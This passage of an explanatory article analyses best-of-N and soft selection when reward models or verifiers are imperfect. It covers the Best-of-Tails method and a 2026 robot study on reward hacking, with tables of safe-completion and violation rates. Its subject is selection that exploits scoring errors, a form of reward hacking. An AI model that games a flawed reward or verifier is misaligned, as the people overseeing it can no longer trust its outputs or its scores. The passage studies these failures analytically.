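Suppose 999 of 1,000 candidates score 0 and one scores 0.999. With κ₀ = 0.1 and β = 100, Best-of-Tails sets α to 1.69 and returns the high-scoring answer 32% of the time. It should always return that answer if it is the only correct proof in the set, and avoid it if it is nonsense that the reward model scores too highly. κ̂ is the same in both cases because it is computed from the scores.

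Using the median for κ₀ creates a similar problem for the reward model as a whole. A prompt with the median κ̂ always gets α = 1.5, whether the reward model is excellent or useless. The method identifies prompts with unusual score distributions for a given reward model, but doesn't measure whether that model is more trustworthy than another.

Best-of-Tails could still work if the shape of the score distribution correlates with how accurate the scores are. For example, a reward model might give many answers near-maximum scores mainly on prompts where it can't distinguish good answers from bad ones. Checking this for a particular reward model requires true rewards on at least some prompts.

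Random noise is easier to detect without labels if the engineer has two scores with independent errors for each answer. In the earlier Gaussian example, true reward and noise each have variance 1, so each reward model's scores have variance 2, and the covariance between the two models' scores is 1, the variance of true reward. The engineer can work out from these two numbers that half of any score is noise on average. But any error the models share also adds to the covariance, so the engineer would count it as true reward.

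### Robots with a faulty verifier

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one value of β works for different kinds of error. The experiments used a simulated robot controlled by a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements at a time. A verifier simulated the next five control steps of each sequence and scored it for safety and progress, weighted equally. The robot carried out the chosen sequence, and the process repeated.

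The 60 test cases were 20 tasks, such as handing over a can of soda or moving objects without touching an obstacle or a person's hand, each at three levels of difficulty. The researchers ran each case ten times. They added errors only to the verifier's simulation, either misplacing objects by random amounts (with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres in each direction) or making the robot's arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. The table shows how often the robot completed the task without breaking a safety constraint, and how often it broke one.

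| Verifier error | Safe completion, best-of-75 | Safe completion, best β | Best β | Violations, best-of-75 | Violations, best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced objects | 44.5% | 45.8% | 2 | 9.8% | 8.2% |
| Arm too weak | 48.7% | 53.0% | 16 | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm too strong | 47.8% | 52.2% | 8 | 9.5% | 7.2% |

Without any selection, the robot completed 43.8% of runs safely. Khattar and colleagues divided the scores by their typical spread to make β comparable across errors, yet the best β still ranged from 2 to 16. No single β gave both the most safe completions and the fewest violations under every error.

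The advantage of the best β is also uncertain. Each percentage comes from 600 runs and has a standard error of up to 2 points. The researchers chose the best of four values of β using the same runs that they used to measure the improvement, so the optimiser's curse applies to the choice of β. Even if all four values were equally good, the best result would exceed their true rate by up to about 2 points on average.

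Two of the soft-selection results are higher than the 49.8% that best-of-75 achieved with an error-free verifier. Softening may therefore have helped for reasons unrelated to the verifier's errors. For example, the most promising next five steps may not be the best way to finish the task. Combining soft selection with the error-free verifier would have tested this, but the experiments didn't include that combination.

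Some errors could not be detected from the verifier's predictions. When the verifier misplaced objects, Khattar and colleagues tried a rule that discarded every sequence with a predicted violation and chose the remaining sequence with the most progress. The rule chose an unsafe sequence 95 times with 5 candidates at each decision and 161 times with 75. In every case, the verifier had predicted that the sequence was safe.

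The researchers also used error-free scores to find better weights for safety and progress, following Wang and colleagues' method. For the two arm errors, they fitted the weights on three cases and tested them on the other 57. For misplaced objects, they fitted and tested the weights on the same 60 cases. The next table compares the original and fitted weights under soft selection from 75 candidates at β = 16.

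| Verifier error | Safe completion, original | Safe completion, fitted | Violations, original | Violations, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced objects | 45.5% | 47.7% | 8.5% | 9.2% |
| Arm too weak | 54.2% | 48.8% | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| Arm too strong | 52.3% | 53.9% | 5.4% | 4.4% |

When the simulated arm was too strong, calibration raised safe completions from 34 to 43 out of 50 in one group of difficult tasks near people, but the improvement over all the test cases for that error was small. When the arm was too weak, calibration made both measures worse. For misplaced objects, the fitted safety weight was zero, so the system ignored the predicted violations.

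The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because the fitted version did not divide the scores by their spread. When the arm was too weak, this made selection three to four times softer than with the original weights, which may explain part of the decline. The labels also came from only three cases, so the fitted weights may not suit the other 57.
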